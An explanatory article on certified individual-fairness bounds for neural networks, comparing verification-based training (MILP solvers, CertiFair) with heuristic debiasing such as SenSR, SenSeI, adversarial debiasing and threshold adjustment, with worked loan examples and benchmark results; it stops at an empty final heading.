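# Training neural networks with certified fairness bounds: how they work, how they scale and whether they survive distribution shift

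## What a certified fairness bound is

A certified fairness bound is a proven upper limit on how differently a neural network can treat people who are alike in everything that matters for a decision. Researchers compute these bounds with tools from neural network verification, which proves properties of trained networks. Some also include the bound in training, so that the network predicts well while the bound stays small. Almost all of this work uses tables of personal data, such as census and credit records, and small fully connected networks, in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next.

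Suppose a man and a woman with the same income, debts and repayment record apply for the same loan. She has a longer break in her employment history and works fewer hours a week, two differences that tend to go with gender. A network gives him a 0.71 probability of repaying and her 0.58. Whether that difference of 0.13 is unfair depends on whether the two applicants are similar for lending purposes, and on how much difference in treatment is acceptable between similar people.

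### Individual fairness and group fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly. Their definition assumes a task-specific distance d between people, and a classifier that assigns each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes. The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

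D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two distributions lie. For a yes-or-no loan decision, D can be the plain difference in the probability of approval. If the two applicants stand at a distance of 0.05, their probabilities may differ by 0.05 at most, and a difference of 0.13 breaks the rule. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: the output may not change faster than the input.

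Work on certification mostly uses a variant with two thresholds, which John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020) adopted in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*. A network f is individually fair if, for every pair,

d(x, x′) ≤ δ implies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε.

Here δ is the similarity radius, the largest distance at which two people still count as similar. The violation ε is the largest difference in output between similar people, and zero means perfect individual fairness. (John and colleagues swap the two letters, and later papers use both conventions.) *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) connects the two forms by keeping the Lipschitz condition but allowing a small slack τ, so that outputs may differ by up to d(x, x′) + τ. Within a radius of δ, the violation is then at most δ + τ, so a violation figure means little without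 its radius.

The violation also concerns the network's score, not the bank's decision. If the bank approves everyone at 0.5 or above, applicants with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite decisions, although the violation between them is only 0.02. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) uses a definition that is stricter on this point, because the predicted class must not change at all. But this definition applies only to people who differ in nothing except the sensitive attributes, so it would not cover the two loan applicants, who have different employment histories.

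Group fairness compares statistics across demographic groups. The commonest measure is the demographic parity gap,

|Pr(approval | woman) − Pr(approval | man)|.

A network can close this gap and still treat individuals badly. Dwork and colleagues mention firms that interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones. A network can also treat similar people alike and still leave a large gap. In their loan-advertising example, a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and the fair distance splits everyone into a low-credit and a high-credit cluster, far apart. The low-credit cluster contains nine-tenths of the minority and an equal number of people from the majority. If a lender shows the better offer only to the high-credit cluster, similar people are treated identically, but a tenth of the minority sees the offer compared with nine-tenths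 of the majority, a parity gap of 0.8.

Dwork and colleagues also proved that, under their Lipschitz condition, the gap cannot exceed the "earthmover" distance between the groups, which is the smallest average fair distance that members of one group would have to be moved to reproduce the other. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair classifier reaches that limit. Individual fairness therefore guarantees parity only when the chosen distance already places the two groups close together.

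### Who counts as similar

Everything then hangs on the fair distance. The simplest kind weights each feature separately:

d(x, x′) = (Σᵢ θᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ′|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Setting the weight θ of gender to zero means that a difference in gender adds nothing to the distance between two applicants. The weights of the other features can reflect how closely each one correlates with gender. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratla and Weller, 2023) describes a version in which each weight is one divided by the feature's correlation with the protected attribute. A feature with a correlation of 0.8 then gets a weight of 1.25, and one with a correlation of 0.05 gets a weight of 20. Two applicants can therefore differ a good deal in a feature that correlates strongly with gender, such as working hours, and still count as similar, but they can hardly differ at all in one that correlates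 weakly, such as debts. John and colleagues use a related scheme with a separate tolerance for each group of features, which can be infinite for protected attributes and zero for the rest.

A weighted distance treats features one at a time, although gender may show up mainly in a combination of them. The Mahalanobis distance allows for combinations:

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ S (x − x′)).

The matrix S determines how much a change in each direction adds to the distance, including directions that mix several features. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) writes the distance this way, while Wicker and colleagues use the inverse of S in place of S, so a formula from one paper cannot be used unchanged in the other.

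One choice of S ignores differences along a learned sensitive direction. It comes from *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019), which introduced SenSR, a heuristic debiasing method. One fits a simple model that predicts the protected attribute, here gender, from all the other features. Its weight vector a gives the direction along which those features predict gender, and S is the projection that removes this direction and keeps the rest. Suppose that, after rescaling, a = (0.8, −0.6) for length of career break and weekly hours. Two applicants who differ by exactly this vector are at distance 0. Two who differ by (0.6, 0.8), which is at right angles to a, are at distance 1, and two who differ by one unit of career break alone are at distance 0.6. The set of similar people therefore extends along a as far as the valid ranges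 of the features allow. Yurochkin and colleagues call such people comparable instead of similar, because they may differ a lot in ways that should not count.

Benussi and colleagues also measure distance between a second network's internal representations. This allows more complicated notions of similarity but is harder for a person to inspect.

None of these formulas specifies who should count as similar. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the distance, and acknowledged that justifying the assumption that one is available was among the hardest parts of their framework. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) instead fits Mahalanobis distances to data. *Black Loans Matter* (2020) describes learning a distance for lending from pairs of people, where pairs with the same outcome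 but different race count as comparable and pairs with different outcomes do not. This brings individual fairness closer to group fairness, but it requires trusting the recorded outcomes.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, still describe the missing distance as the bottleneck that has kept individual fairness out of wide use. They ask experts whether person i is more like person j or person k, and prove that the answers lead to the true distance if it has the Mahalanobis form and the experts' mistakes follow a particular statistical model. A certificate is a theorem about the chosen distance, so any remaining error in that distance affects what the certificate guarantees. If the distance places the two loan applicants too far apart, even a perfect certificate will not cover them.

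### Local, distributional and global fairness

The violation around a person x, written I(x), is the largest difference between the network's output for x and its output for anyone within distance δ of x. Wicker and colleagues use I(x) to define three levels of fairness.

- Local fairness requires I(x) ≤ ε for given people, such as those in a data set.
- Distributional fairness requires the average of I(x) to stay at or below ε in every population near the observed one. "Near" means inside a Wasserstein ball of radius γ: all populations reachable by moving the observed people at an average cost of at most γ.
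- Global fairness requires I(x) ≤ ε for every possible input.

Suppose a bank certifies each of last year's applicants at ε = 0.02. A recession then brings in many applicants with irregular earnings, who were rare in the training data and for whom the network's output depends heavily on gender. The average violation in the new population is 0.10, so distributional fairness fails even though every local certificate still holds for the person it covers.

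A network can likewise pass the distributional test and fail the global one. Wicker and colleagues give the example of a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small business loan. Such applicants are so rare in any plausible population that a large violation involving them barely changes the average, but global fairness still forbids it. One reason they prefer the distributional version is that solvers spend enormous effort on such unrealistic applicants when checking global fairness.

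But an average can also hide large violations for individuals. The average violation can be 0.01 even if one applicant in fifty has a violation of 0.5, provided the others have none. The three levels therefore can't be ranked simply from weakest to strongest. Global fairness implies the other two at the same ε, but a network can satisfy distributional fairness and still fail the local test for a particular person in the original data.

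### Certificates lie above the violation, attacks below it

Computing the violation exactly requires checking every similar person, which is intractable in general for neural networks. The two ways to approximate the violation err in opposite directions.

An attack starts from one applicant and follows the gradient of the network's output to search for a similar person whom the network treats as differently as possible. Yurochkin and colleagues liken such audits to correspondence studies, in which investigators send out the same résumé under different names. Any pair the attack finds is a real example, so the network's largest violation is at least that large. It may be larger, because the search can stop too early or look in the wrong place. Kim and colleagues note that no method based on sampled pairs can guarantee fairness for all pairs, so more sampling does not solve this problem.

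A certificate is an upper bound on the fairness violation. The method encloses all similar people in a simpler set, computes a range that contains every output the network could produce on that set, and uses the width of the range as the bound. The true violation never exceeds this bound because the set includes all similar people and the range includes all their outputs.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the error with a toy network. The network has a protected feature x₁, which can take any value from 0 to 8, and another feature x₂, which may move by up to 1 in either direction. Two hidden neurons compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 6x₂), and the output is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂. For a person at (4, 0), the output is 0.2. Across all similar people, it ranges from −0.6 to 1, so the true violation is 0.8. A search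 that got only as far as (6, 0) would find an output of −0.2 and report a violation of 0.4. Interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers, puts each hidden neuron between 0 and 14 and the output between −1.8 and 1, and the certificate is 2.8.

Most of that excess comes from treating the two neurons as independent. The output can be −1.8 only if both neurons equal 14, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at once. The rest arises because the width measures the difference in output between the two most extreme similar people, rather than between each of them and the person at (4, 0).

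The ordering of attack, truth and certificate holds only if the attack compares people who are similar, meaning within δ of each other under the original distance. Wicker and colleagues run their attack over the whole enclosing box, whose corners can lie further away than δ. A pair found there would not prove a violation under the original distance.

A large certificate can mean either that the network treats similar people differently or that the bound is loose. John and colleagues describe their verifiers as sound but incomplete, meaning that a proof of fairness is always correct, but failure to find one does not show that the network is unfair. Zhang and Sun list three outcomes of verification (verified, falsified and undecided) and cite an earlier study of 25 classifiers in which 19 were falsified, six undecided and none verified. A score that counts only successful proofs does not distinguish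 unfair cases from undecided ones. For example, the verification tool that Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present in *NNV3* reports the proportion of inputs with a fairness proof, so an input without one lowers the score whether or not the network is unfair there.

When a network's outputs are probabilities, no two of them can differ by more than 1, so a certified bound of 1 holds for any network and is uninformative. Wicker and colleagues obtained distributional certificates of 0.999 to 1.000 on three census tasks for networks whose only fairness measure was leaving out the gender column during training.

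### Training against the bound

The usual remedy is to make the certificate part of what the network learns to minimise:

total loss = prediction loss + α × certified bound.

The weight α controls how strongly fairness counts relative to accuracy during training. At α = 0, training is ordinary. If α is very large, the network can drift towards giving everyone the same score, which is perfectly fair but useless for prediction. Benussi and colleagues write the trade-off as λ times the prediction loss plus (1 − λ) times the fairness term, which is equivalent to α = (1 − λ)/λ. They use λ = 1 (α = 0) for the first half of training and λ = 0.5 (α = 1) for the second.

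Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts each of the network's weights according to whether a small increase would raise or lower the total loss. The bound must therefore be differentiable with respect to those weights, at least almost everywhere. Interval bounds meet this requirement because they consist of additions, multiplications and simple functions such as the maximum. An exact solver's result is harder to differentiate because it comes from a branching search. Benussi and colleagues therefore use the solver to find the worst similar person, hold that person fixed, and differentiate the network's output at that point.

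Minimising an upper bound on the fairness violation has an advantage over minimising the violation found by an attack, because the true violation cannot exceed the bound. Part of any improvement may still come from the bound getting tighter while the network's behaviour hardly changes. Training with this penalty also does not guarantee fairness by itself. Ma and colleagues, who use interval widths as a training loss, note that a fixed number of descent steps can leave unfair cases. The guarantee comes from recomputing the certificate on the trained network.

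### Three meanings of "scales"

Papers in this field often describe a method as one that scales, which can mean quite different things. One meaning concerns the time each training step takes. The interval bound of Wicker and colleagues requires about two ordinary passes through the network per person, whereas the running time of the exact solver of Benussi and colleagues can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

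Another is the largest network that anyone has trained or certified with the method. That size depends on the hardware, how long the researchers were willing to wait, and whether they used the bound during training or only to check the network afterwards.

The last question is whether the bound stays tight as networks grow, and speed does not help with this. Wicker and colleagues found that their certificates rose steadily with network size, and attributed the rise to accumulated approximation error, "not necessarily" to less fair classifiers. Benussi and colleagues also saw certified values rise when they checked networks with up to 2,048 neurons in each of two layers. They had stopped the solver after three minutes, and suspected that the values rose because it was further from finishing on the larger networks.

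## How heuristic debiasing works and what it leaves unproved

Most methods for training fairer networks do not compute a fairness bound. They change the inputs or the loss to reduce some measured form of unfairness, and their users then check the result on test data. Certified training is worth using only if it improves on this heuristic debiasing. It cannot do so under one common definition of similarity, because the simplest heuristic already achieves perfect fairness under that definition.

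### Removing the protected attribute

One heuristic, called fairness through unawareness, is to delete the gender column before training. Suppose two applicants count as similar only if they agree in everything except gender. A network without a gender input receives identical numbers for both and returns identical scores. The fairness violation is therefore zero for every similar pair, whatever the network's weights, and proving this requires no solver, penalty or extra training time. Certified training could at most recover a little accuracy by keeping the gender column and allowing a small violation.

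Zhang and Sun's definition of fairness compares people who differ only in their sensitive attributes, so a new network that doesn't take those attributes as inputs satisfies it without verification. Verification is still useful for existing networks that do, for example when a bank has already bought one that takes gender as an input.

The argument fails once the fair distance also covers features that correlate with gender. The woman in the loan example has a longer career break and shorter working hours, and a network can use both without receiving her gender. Benussi and colleagues trained networks without the sensitive columns and certified them under such distances. At a radius of 0.25, every network had a certified violation above 0.5, enough to put two similar people on opposite sides of an approval threshold of 0.5. These figures are upper bounds, so such pairs may not exist, but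 deleting the sensitive columns no longer provides a useful certificate.

Yurochkin and colleagues went beyond deleting a single column and tested a version that projects the sensitive directions out of the data before training, including the direction along which other features predict gender. If the distance ignores the same directions, the network receives identical inputs for two people at distance zero, so the violation at radius zero is again exactly zero. Certified training therefore adds something only when the distance covers correlated features and projection cannot remove the problem exactly, either because the radius is above zero or because similarity is more complicated than ignoring a few fixed directions.

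### Penalising a group gap

Group penalties leave the inputs alone and change the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + α × |average score of women − average score of men|.

The computer calculates the two averages for each batch of training data. If the women's average is lower, the gradient of the penalty raises women's scores and lowers men's, and a larger α strengthens this effect. The penalty uses scores because approval rates jump when a score crosses the threshold and are flat everywhere else, so they provide no useful gradient for training. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) call this gap regularisation in *FFB*, a benchmark of group fairness methods. They also tested penalties on the statistical dependence between predictions and the protected attribute. One of these, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), can also penalise differences between groups whose averages are equal.

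Equal average scores do not guarantee equal approval rates. If every woman scores 0.45, while half the men score 0.20 and the other half 0.70, both averages are 0.45, so the penalty is zero. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves half the men and no women.

A group penalty doesn't prove that the gap between groups is small, but that gap is easier to check after training than a violation of individual fairness, because it is a difference between averages. With 10,000 randomly chosen women and 10,000 randomly chosen men held back from training, the measured difference in approval rates is within about 0.014 of the true difference with 95% confidence, provided the population stays the same.

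### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing trains two networks against each other. The predictor estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a second network, the adversary, learns to infer the applicant's gender from the predictor's output. Each update of the predictor lowers its own prediction loss and raises the adversary's loss. If the adversary does no better than chance after training, the output should carry little information about gender. In a variant called LAFTR, the adversary's input is the predictor's internal representation of the applicant instead of the final score.

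The weak point is the adversary, which may fail to predict gender because the output contains no information about it, or because the adversary is too small, has trained too briefly or has settled on a poor solution. A stronger adversary might still succeed. Even a perfect result would apply only to the group statistic.

Adversarial debiasing is also hard to control. In most of the methods Han and colleagues tested, a larger penalty weight reliably increased fairness, but the results for adversarial debiasing were scattered and showed no consistent trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

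### SenSR and SenSeI

SenSR addresses individual fairness directly. It replaces each person in the training data with the similar person on whom the network does worst, as far as a gradient search can find. The search applies a penalty c for distance from the real person, and a budget b limits the average distance. One training step for a batch works as follows.

1. For each person x with recorded outcome y, search for the person x\* who maximises loss(x\*, y) − c · d(x, x\*)².
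2. Adjust the price: c ← max(0, c − s · (b − D)), where D is the average of d(x, x\*)² over the batch and s is a step size.
3. Update the network's weights by gradient descent on the average of loss(x\*, y).

If the distance D to the people the search finds exceeds the budget b, the penalty on distance rises and the next search stays closer. Moving along a sensitive direction adds nothing to D, so the search can change gender and its correlates freely even when b is zero. Because x\* keeps the outcome recorded for x, the network learns to predict that outcome for both.

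The search accounts for most of the computation. An ordinary training step takes one forward pass, which computes the predictions, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Each search step adds another pair of passes. In *SenSeI*, Yurochkin and Sun (2020) used 10 search steps per update for SenSR on a data set of online comments and 60 on a set of short biographies, so each update took 11 and 61 pairs of passes, respectively.

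SenSR's search maximises prediction error, not the difference in treatment. Suppose the man in the loan example repaid and the network gave him a score of 0.71. A similar person with a score of 0.95 would have a lower error, so the search would move away from that person even though the two scores differ by 0.24.

SenSeI, short for sensitive set invariance, corrects this. Its search looks for the similar person whose output differs most from that of x, and its loss keeps accuracy and fairness apart:

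total loss = loss(x, y) + α × difference between the outputs for x and x\*.

In a simulated example, Yurochkin and Sun moved gradually from an accurate but unfair classifier to a fair one by raising α. SenSR already produced the fair one with a budget of zero. For the same number of search steps, SenSeI needs one more pair of passes per update than SenSR because its loss uses the outputs for both people.

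### How an unfair network passes the search

The local slope that guides a gradient search can be misleading. Let t be an applicant's position along a sensitive direction, with valid values from 0 to 3, and suppose the network computes

f(t) = 0.5 + 0.4 · max(0, t − 2).

For an applicant at t = 0, the slope is zero, so the search never moves and returns a violation of 0. But a similar person at t = 3 scores 0.9, compared with the applicant's 0.5, so the true violation is 0.4. Training does not fix this if no applicant in the data lies beyond t = 2, because the fairness term and its gradient are then both zero. Interval arithmetic avoids the problem by bounding max(0, t − 2) between 0 and 1, and the output between 0.5 and 0.9, which gives the correct certificate of 0.4.

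Larger steps or several starting points would solve this small example, but the search still wouldn't be a proof. Benussi and colleagues name this lack of a worst-case guarantee as the main difference between SenSR and their solver-based training. Yurochkin and colleagues observed that SenSR may fail to reduce unfairness if its step along the sensitive directions is too small.

Both the SenSR and the SenSeI paper nevertheless describe the trained networks as certifiably fair. The theorems behind this description concern sampling error. Let R be the largest average difference in output that anyone could produce by moving the population within budget b. Yurochkin and Sun prove that R calculated on n training people approaches R for the whole population, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. They also show that, for any price c ≥ 0,

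R ≤ c · b + average over x of max over x′ of [difference in output − c · d(x, x′)].

The right-hand side is a true upper bound if the inner maximum is computed exactly. For a neural network, gradient search may return less than the maximum, and the calculated value can then fall below R. The theorems account for the difference between the sample and the population, but not for the difference between the search result and the maximum.

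The second gap can invalidate the guarantee from the first result. Another result in the paper shows that the share of people with a violation of at least τ, at a radius equal to the budget, cannot exceed R/τ. If R is 0.02, at most 10% of people have a violation of 0.2 or more. If the search finds 0.02 but the true R is 0.10, the limit for the same violation is 50%.

### Measured results for individual fairness

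Several of these methods can be compared on the Adult data set, which contains US census records and is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Yurochkin and colleagues copied every test record, changing only the spouse label from husband to wife or only gender and race, and counted how often all copies received the same prediction. The SenSeI figures come from Yurochkin and Sun, who repeated the set-up. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for high and low earners. The gender gap summarises the difference between men and women in how often the network classifies each income group correctly.

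| Method | Balanced accuracy | Same prediction for husband and wife | Same prediction for every gender and race | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 0.179 |
| Projection | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 0.145 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 0.082 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 0.068 |
| SenSeI | 76.8% | 94.5% | 96.3% | 0.043 |

Projection scores perfectly on gender and race, as it must, and loses almost no accuracy. But it barely helps with the spouse label, which indirectly reveals gender. Adversarial debiasing more than halves the gender gap but leaves both measures of individual fairness worse than ordinary training does.

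SenSR and SenSeI improve every fairness measure but lower balanced accuracy by four to six points. They improve results on the spouse label even though neither method's sensitive directions included the husband and wife columns. About 6% of the pairs still receive different predictions, and the test covers only one change per person.

More bias remains after debiasing in text classifiers. Yurochkin and Sun trained classifiers to detect toxic comments, then made 50 versions of each test comment, each with a different identity word, such as "gay" or "straight". After ordinary training, 62% of the comments received the same verdict in all 50 versions. SenSR raised this to 73% and SenSeI to 77%, with a loss of between one and two points of balanced accuracy. Even with SenSeI, the verdict on nearly a quarter of the comments still depended on the identity mentioned. When the task was to predict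 people's occupations from their biographies, both methods raised agreement between male and female versions from 94% to almost 98% without losing accuracy.

Such success can be narrow. In an earlier experiment, Yurochkin and colleagues trained a classifier to rate words as positive or negative and used SenSR to make it treat all personal names alike. When they built the distance from the same names used in the test, the race gap in sentiment scores fell from 7.01 to 0.11. However, the gap between a sentence about Italian food and one about Mexican food was 1.11, compared with 0.23 when they built the distance from a broader list of names. They call this fairness overfitting. A certificate based on the narrower distance would have the same weakness.

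### Benchmarks with equal tuning

Larger benchmarks exist only for group fairness. Han and colleagues built one because published results were hard to compare. Reported accuracies on the Adult data set alone differed by up to 17 percentage points. They ran 45,079 experiments on 14 tabular and image data sets. The debiasing method HSIC gave the best overall trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but it did less well on images.

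They also found that some popular data sets are poor tests of fairness. On the German credit data, which Benussi and colleagues also use, ordinary training produced a gender gap of 7.4 percentage points in positive predictions, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points across ten runs. When the baseline varies this much, an apparent improvement could easily be noise.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked whether fairness methods beat a much simpler method. The simpler method trains the most accurate model available, ignoring fairness, and then sets a separate approval threshold for each group so that error rates are nearly equal. Earlier comparisons were often uneven because the methods started from different underlying models or aimed for different degrees of equality.

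To remove the first problem, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" each fairness-trained model by resetting its group thresholds purely for accuracy, which shows how good its underlying scores are. To remove the second, they use a linear program to find the best thresholds for any permitted gap in error rates. They trained 11,000 models on six tabular data sets of up to 2.3 million rows. In the main experiments, they tested each of 20 methods with 50 random settings per data set.

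In every case, adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. One of the stronger fairness methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. On three of the five main data sets, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, so these methods sometimes help by improving prediction. Theory supports the overall result, because adjusting thresholds is close to optimal for equalising error rates when the scores are close to the best possible predictions under squared error.

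However, separate thresholds, the strongest method in this benchmark, do not provide individual fairness. If the threshold is 0.45 for women and 0.55 for men, a man and a woman who both score 0.50 receive opposite decisions, even if they differ only in gender. Deleting the gender column rules out this difference in treatment.

Later findings are mostly similar. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes an adjuster that corrects a finished model's predictions and almost exactly matches methods that intervene during training. However, *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) examined two established corrections of this kind, Threshold Optimizer and Calibrated Equalized Odds, and found that neither was always robust and that each did better on different benchmarks. This is compatible with Cruz and Hardt's result because their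 result depends on starting with a very accurate model.

The most thorough recent test used images. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tuned ordinary training and each debiasing method separately on seven data sets, using over 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. Many of the methods did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. When the task was to recognise wavy hair in photographs of celebrities, one penalty method raised the demographic parity score from 67 to 93 out of 100 but cut accuracy from 86.6% to 80.3%.

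Tan and colleagues also checked whether each method improved accuracy for both groups, rather than narrowing the gap by making one group worse off. A standard gap penalty never improved accuracy for both groups on the test data, and it lowered accuracy for both on five of the seven data sets. LAFTR helped both groups on three data sets, but on three others it helped the better-off group and harmed the other. RandAugment, which randomly distorts training images and has no fairness term, improved accuracy for both groups on all seven.

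How much tuning matters seems to depend on the context. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser and pretrained weights affected both accuracy and fairness. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tried 25 settings for each training-time method on synthetic tables generated under differential privacy, which limits what the data reveal about any one person. Tuning changed the trade-off only slightly, and the gains remained modest and inconsistent, as they were with default settings.

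### How large the networks are

The largest networks in the SenSR and SenSeI papers have a single hidden layer of 2,000 neurons, or about 1.5 million weights. For the comments and biographies, this layer takes its input from BERT, a much larger language model that converts each text into 768 numbers. Yurochkin and Sun first adapted BERT to the task without a fairness term and then left it fixed. They therefore ran the fairness search only through the small network, and measured distance between BERT's numbers rather than between the texts. Han and colleagues used the same arrangement when they tested group penalties on text.

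Group methods have been applied to larger models because they need no search and no measure of distance between people. Tan and colleagues applied them to entire image classifiers. They also tested two debiased versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found that substantial gaps remained. The largest model in their study, Llama 4 Scout, has 109 billion parameters, but they only measured the fairness of its answers and did not train it to be fairer. Larger models were not consistently fairer. The 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA had a higher average accuracy than the 7-billion version (71% versus 68%), but also a larger accuracy gap between groups (7.3 points versus 3.9).

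Tan and colleagues left individual fairness out of their benchmark because it is hard to define when the people in two images count as similar. Extending either SenSR or certified training to images would require solving that problem first.

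## Certifying every pair of similar people during training

Two methods use network verification tools to catch violations that gradient search can miss. Both aim at global fairness, which covers every possible pair of similar people. Benussi and colleagues express the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) joins two copies of the network into one and runs an existing verifier on the result. Both methods can prove global fairness for a finished network, but neither minimises the global violation itself during training.

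### Two applicants in one optimisation problem

For a network f, a fair distance d and a radius δ, Benussi and colleagues look for the global violation:

max |f(x′) − f(x″)| over all x′ and x″ with d(x′, x″) ≤ δ.

The solver can pick both applicants from anywhere in the range of valid inputs, so the approximation of the network has to hold across that whole range. Most verifiers check only whether small changes to one given input can alter the prediction, and they approximate the network only near that input.

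The encoding contains two copies of the network with the same weights, one for each applicant. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z, which is linear, and then applies a nonlinear activation function. For each neuron, the method divides the possible range of z into pieces at grid points and encloses the activation between two straight lines on each piece. For example, between z = 0 and z = 1, the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns the final sum into a probability, lies above the line joining its endpoints and below the tangent at the midpoint. At z = 0.5, these lines confine the output to between 0.616 and 0.622. Binary variables record which piece z falls on. With 32 grid points, the largest error for the sigmoid is about 0.00001. For ReLU, the common activation max(0, z), the encoding is exact.

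A verifier that compares two scores has to account for the final sigmoid, because the sigmoid shrinks some differences more than others. Final sums of 0 and 1 become probabilities that differ by 0.23, while those for sums of 3 and 4 differ by only 0.03. A verifier that checks a single prediction can ignore the sigmoid, because it doesn't change which side of the approval threshold a score falls on.

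The fair distance also needs a linear form. For a Mahalanobis distance, the encoding rotates the features so that the matrix S weights each direction separately, and then limits the difference between the applicants in each direction. In the earlier example with the sensitive direction (0.8, −0.6), that direction has weight zero, so no limit applies to it. One constraint remains:

−δ ≤ 0.6 · (difference in career break) + 0.8 · (difference in weekly hours) ≤ δ.

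With more features, these limits form a box around the set of similar people, and the corners of the box lie outside that set. If 36 directions count equally, each corner is 6δ from the center, which can make the certificate larger than necessary.

### What the solver returns, and why it can take so long

A gradient search from t = 0 finds no violation for the earlier function f(t) = 0.5 + 0.4 · max(0, t − 2), with t between 0 and 3. In each of the two copies of the network, the neuron is either off (t ≤ 2) or on (t ≥ 2), so there are four combinations. The network is linear within each combination, so a linear program can quickly find the largest difference between the two outputs. This difference is 0 if both neurons are off and 0.4 in the other three cases, so the global violation is 0.4.

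Real networks have far too many combinations to list. The solver therefore starts by letting the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, which gives an upper limit on the difference. It then fixes the variables to 0 or 1 step by step, and each choice creates a branch. It discards a branch once that branch's upper limit falls below the difference for a pair it has already found. At any moment it can report the largest difference found so far and an upper limit on the difference in the remaining branches.

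Suppose these numbers are 0.12 and 0.30 when time runs out. The bank can use 0.30 as a certificate, although finishing the search might have lowered it. Before treating 0.12 as proof of a violation of that size, someone must check the pair's original distance and run both applicants through the real network, because the solver used the enclosing box and an approximate sigmoid.

Solving time can grow exponentially because of the number of branches. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) explains that each ReLU neuron splits the problem in two, so n neurons can produce 2ⁿ branches. Two copies of a network with two layers of 16 neurons have 64 neurons in total, which allows 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The time for each linear program grows only with the cube of the encoding's size, but the solver may need to solve exponentially many of them.

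It usually needs far fewer, because it discards many branches and some neurons can only be on or can only be off. When Benussi and colleagues varied the time limit at a radius of 0.2, the certified values improved most in the first 200 seconds and then seemed to level off. They also certified networks of one to four layers trained without the sensitive columns, and the certified violation tended to fall with depth. They suggest that deeper networks may depend less on the exact value of any one feature, but they did not test this explanation.

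### Training with one applicant held fixed

The training loop uses a smaller version of the same problem. For each batch, it works as follows.

1. Compute the network's score for every person x in the batch.
2. For each x, fix the inputs of one copy at x and solve a MILP for the similar person x\* whose score differs most.
3. Run each x\* through the real network.
4. Update the weights by gradient descent on λ · loss(x, y) + (1 − λ) · |f(x) − f(x\*)|.

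Fixing x makes the output of one copy of the network a known number. In the example with 32 neurons, this reduces the number of on-off combinations from 1.8 × 10¹⁹ to about 4.3 billion. Even so, the networks in the main comparison took about three hours to train on average.

Fixing x also limits the penalty to people similar to a training applicant. Suppose the network's score depends on gender only for people with debts above €200,000, and nobody in the training data owes more than €100,000. If debts count heavily in the fair distance, no one similar to a training applicant owes more than €200,000 either. The penalty is then zero and doesn't correct the network, although the global violation may be large.

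The penalty uses the network's real output at x\*, not the solver's upper limit. If the solver stops early, x\* may not be the similar person with the largest violation, so the penalty can understate even the local violation. The global guarantee comes only after training, when the solver again searches over both applicants.

Experiments by Benussi and colleagues support the claim that the local penalty works well on small networks. On the Adult data, the global certificates averaged 0.006 with the penalty and 0.063 with SenSR. Benussi and colleagues also write that their method is guaranteed to outperform SenSR at any radius up to the one used in training. This does not follow, because gradient descent may stop at a poor solution and a small penalty covers only the applicants in the training data.

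### CertiFair's product network

Khedr and Shoukry certify decisions instead of scores. Two people count as similar if each feature i differs by at most a tolerance δᵢ, and the network is fair if all similar pairs receive the same decision. The strict version allows only the sensitive attributes to differ, while the relaxed version also allows small differences in numerical features such as age.

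To check this, they build a "product network", which takes the features of both applicants side by side. If a layer of the original network has weights W, the corresponding layer of the product network has

[ W 0 ]
[ 0 W ],

where the zeros keep the two applicants' calculations apart. A final layer outputs 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they agree. A question about pairs thus becomes an ordinary verification question: can any input made of two similar people produce a 1?

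CertiFair uses a verifier called PeregriNN to answer this question. Where a neuron's sum z can be either positive or negative, PeregriNN replaces the ReLU with a triangle that contains it. If the resulting problem has no solution, no unfair pair exists. Otherwise, PeregriNN refines the triangles until it finds an actual unfair pair or proves that none exists. It always reaches an answer given enough time, but the problem is NP-hard, so it can again take exponential time.

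### Penalising the whole range of scores

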